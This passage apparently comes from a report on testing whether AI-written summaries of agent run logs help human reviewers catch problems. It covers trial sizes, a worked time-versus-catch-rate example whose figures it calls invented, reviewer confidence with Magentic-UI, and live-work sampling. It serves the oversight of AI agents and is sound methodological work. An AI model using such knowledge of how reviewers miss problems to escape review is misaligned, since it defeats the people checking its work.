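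A summary might also succeed by saving time while reviewers do equally well. This is harder to show, because finding no significant difference doesn't prove that reviewers do equally well. The team has to decide in advance how much worse the result could be and still be acceptable. For example, the team might accept reviewers missing at most ten percentage points more problems with the summary than with the log. If the true miss rate is 45% for both, showing that the summary meets this limit would take about 390 judgements of bad runs per format, or nearly 100 reviewers.

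Summaries can be worth using even if reviewers catch a smaller share of the problems in the runs they check. Suppose a reviewer has four hours for 100 runs, ten of which have problems. Reading a raw log takes 12 minutes, so the reviewer gets through 20 runs. On average, two of those have problems, and a reviewer who catches 60% of problems would find 1.2. If reading a summary takes two minutes, the reviewer can cover all 100 runs and, with a catch rate of only 45%, would find 4.5 problems on average. These figures are invented, but a real trial would provide the times and catch rates for the same calculation.

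Tests of summaries should set a separate standard for reviewers' confidence. With Magentic-UI's new interface, participants were more confident when they missed a wrong answer (4.82) than when they caught one (4.23), so their confidence did not show which decisions needed a second opinion. A summary that produced this pattern should fail the test, even if it saved time. Reviewers should be less confident when they are wrong, because a reviewer with doubts can still open the log or ask a colleague.

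A summarizer that does well in laboratory tests still needs a trial on live work, where logs have unexpected formats and most runs may be fine. A team could randomly assign new runs to review with or without a summary and compare the outcomes. Because nobody would know in advance which runs have serious problems, experts would have to read a random sample of the accepted runs in full. If 5% of accepted runs had a serious problem, a sample of 200 would contain about ten such runs, enough for a rough estimate of what reviewers miss but too few to compare two summarizers.
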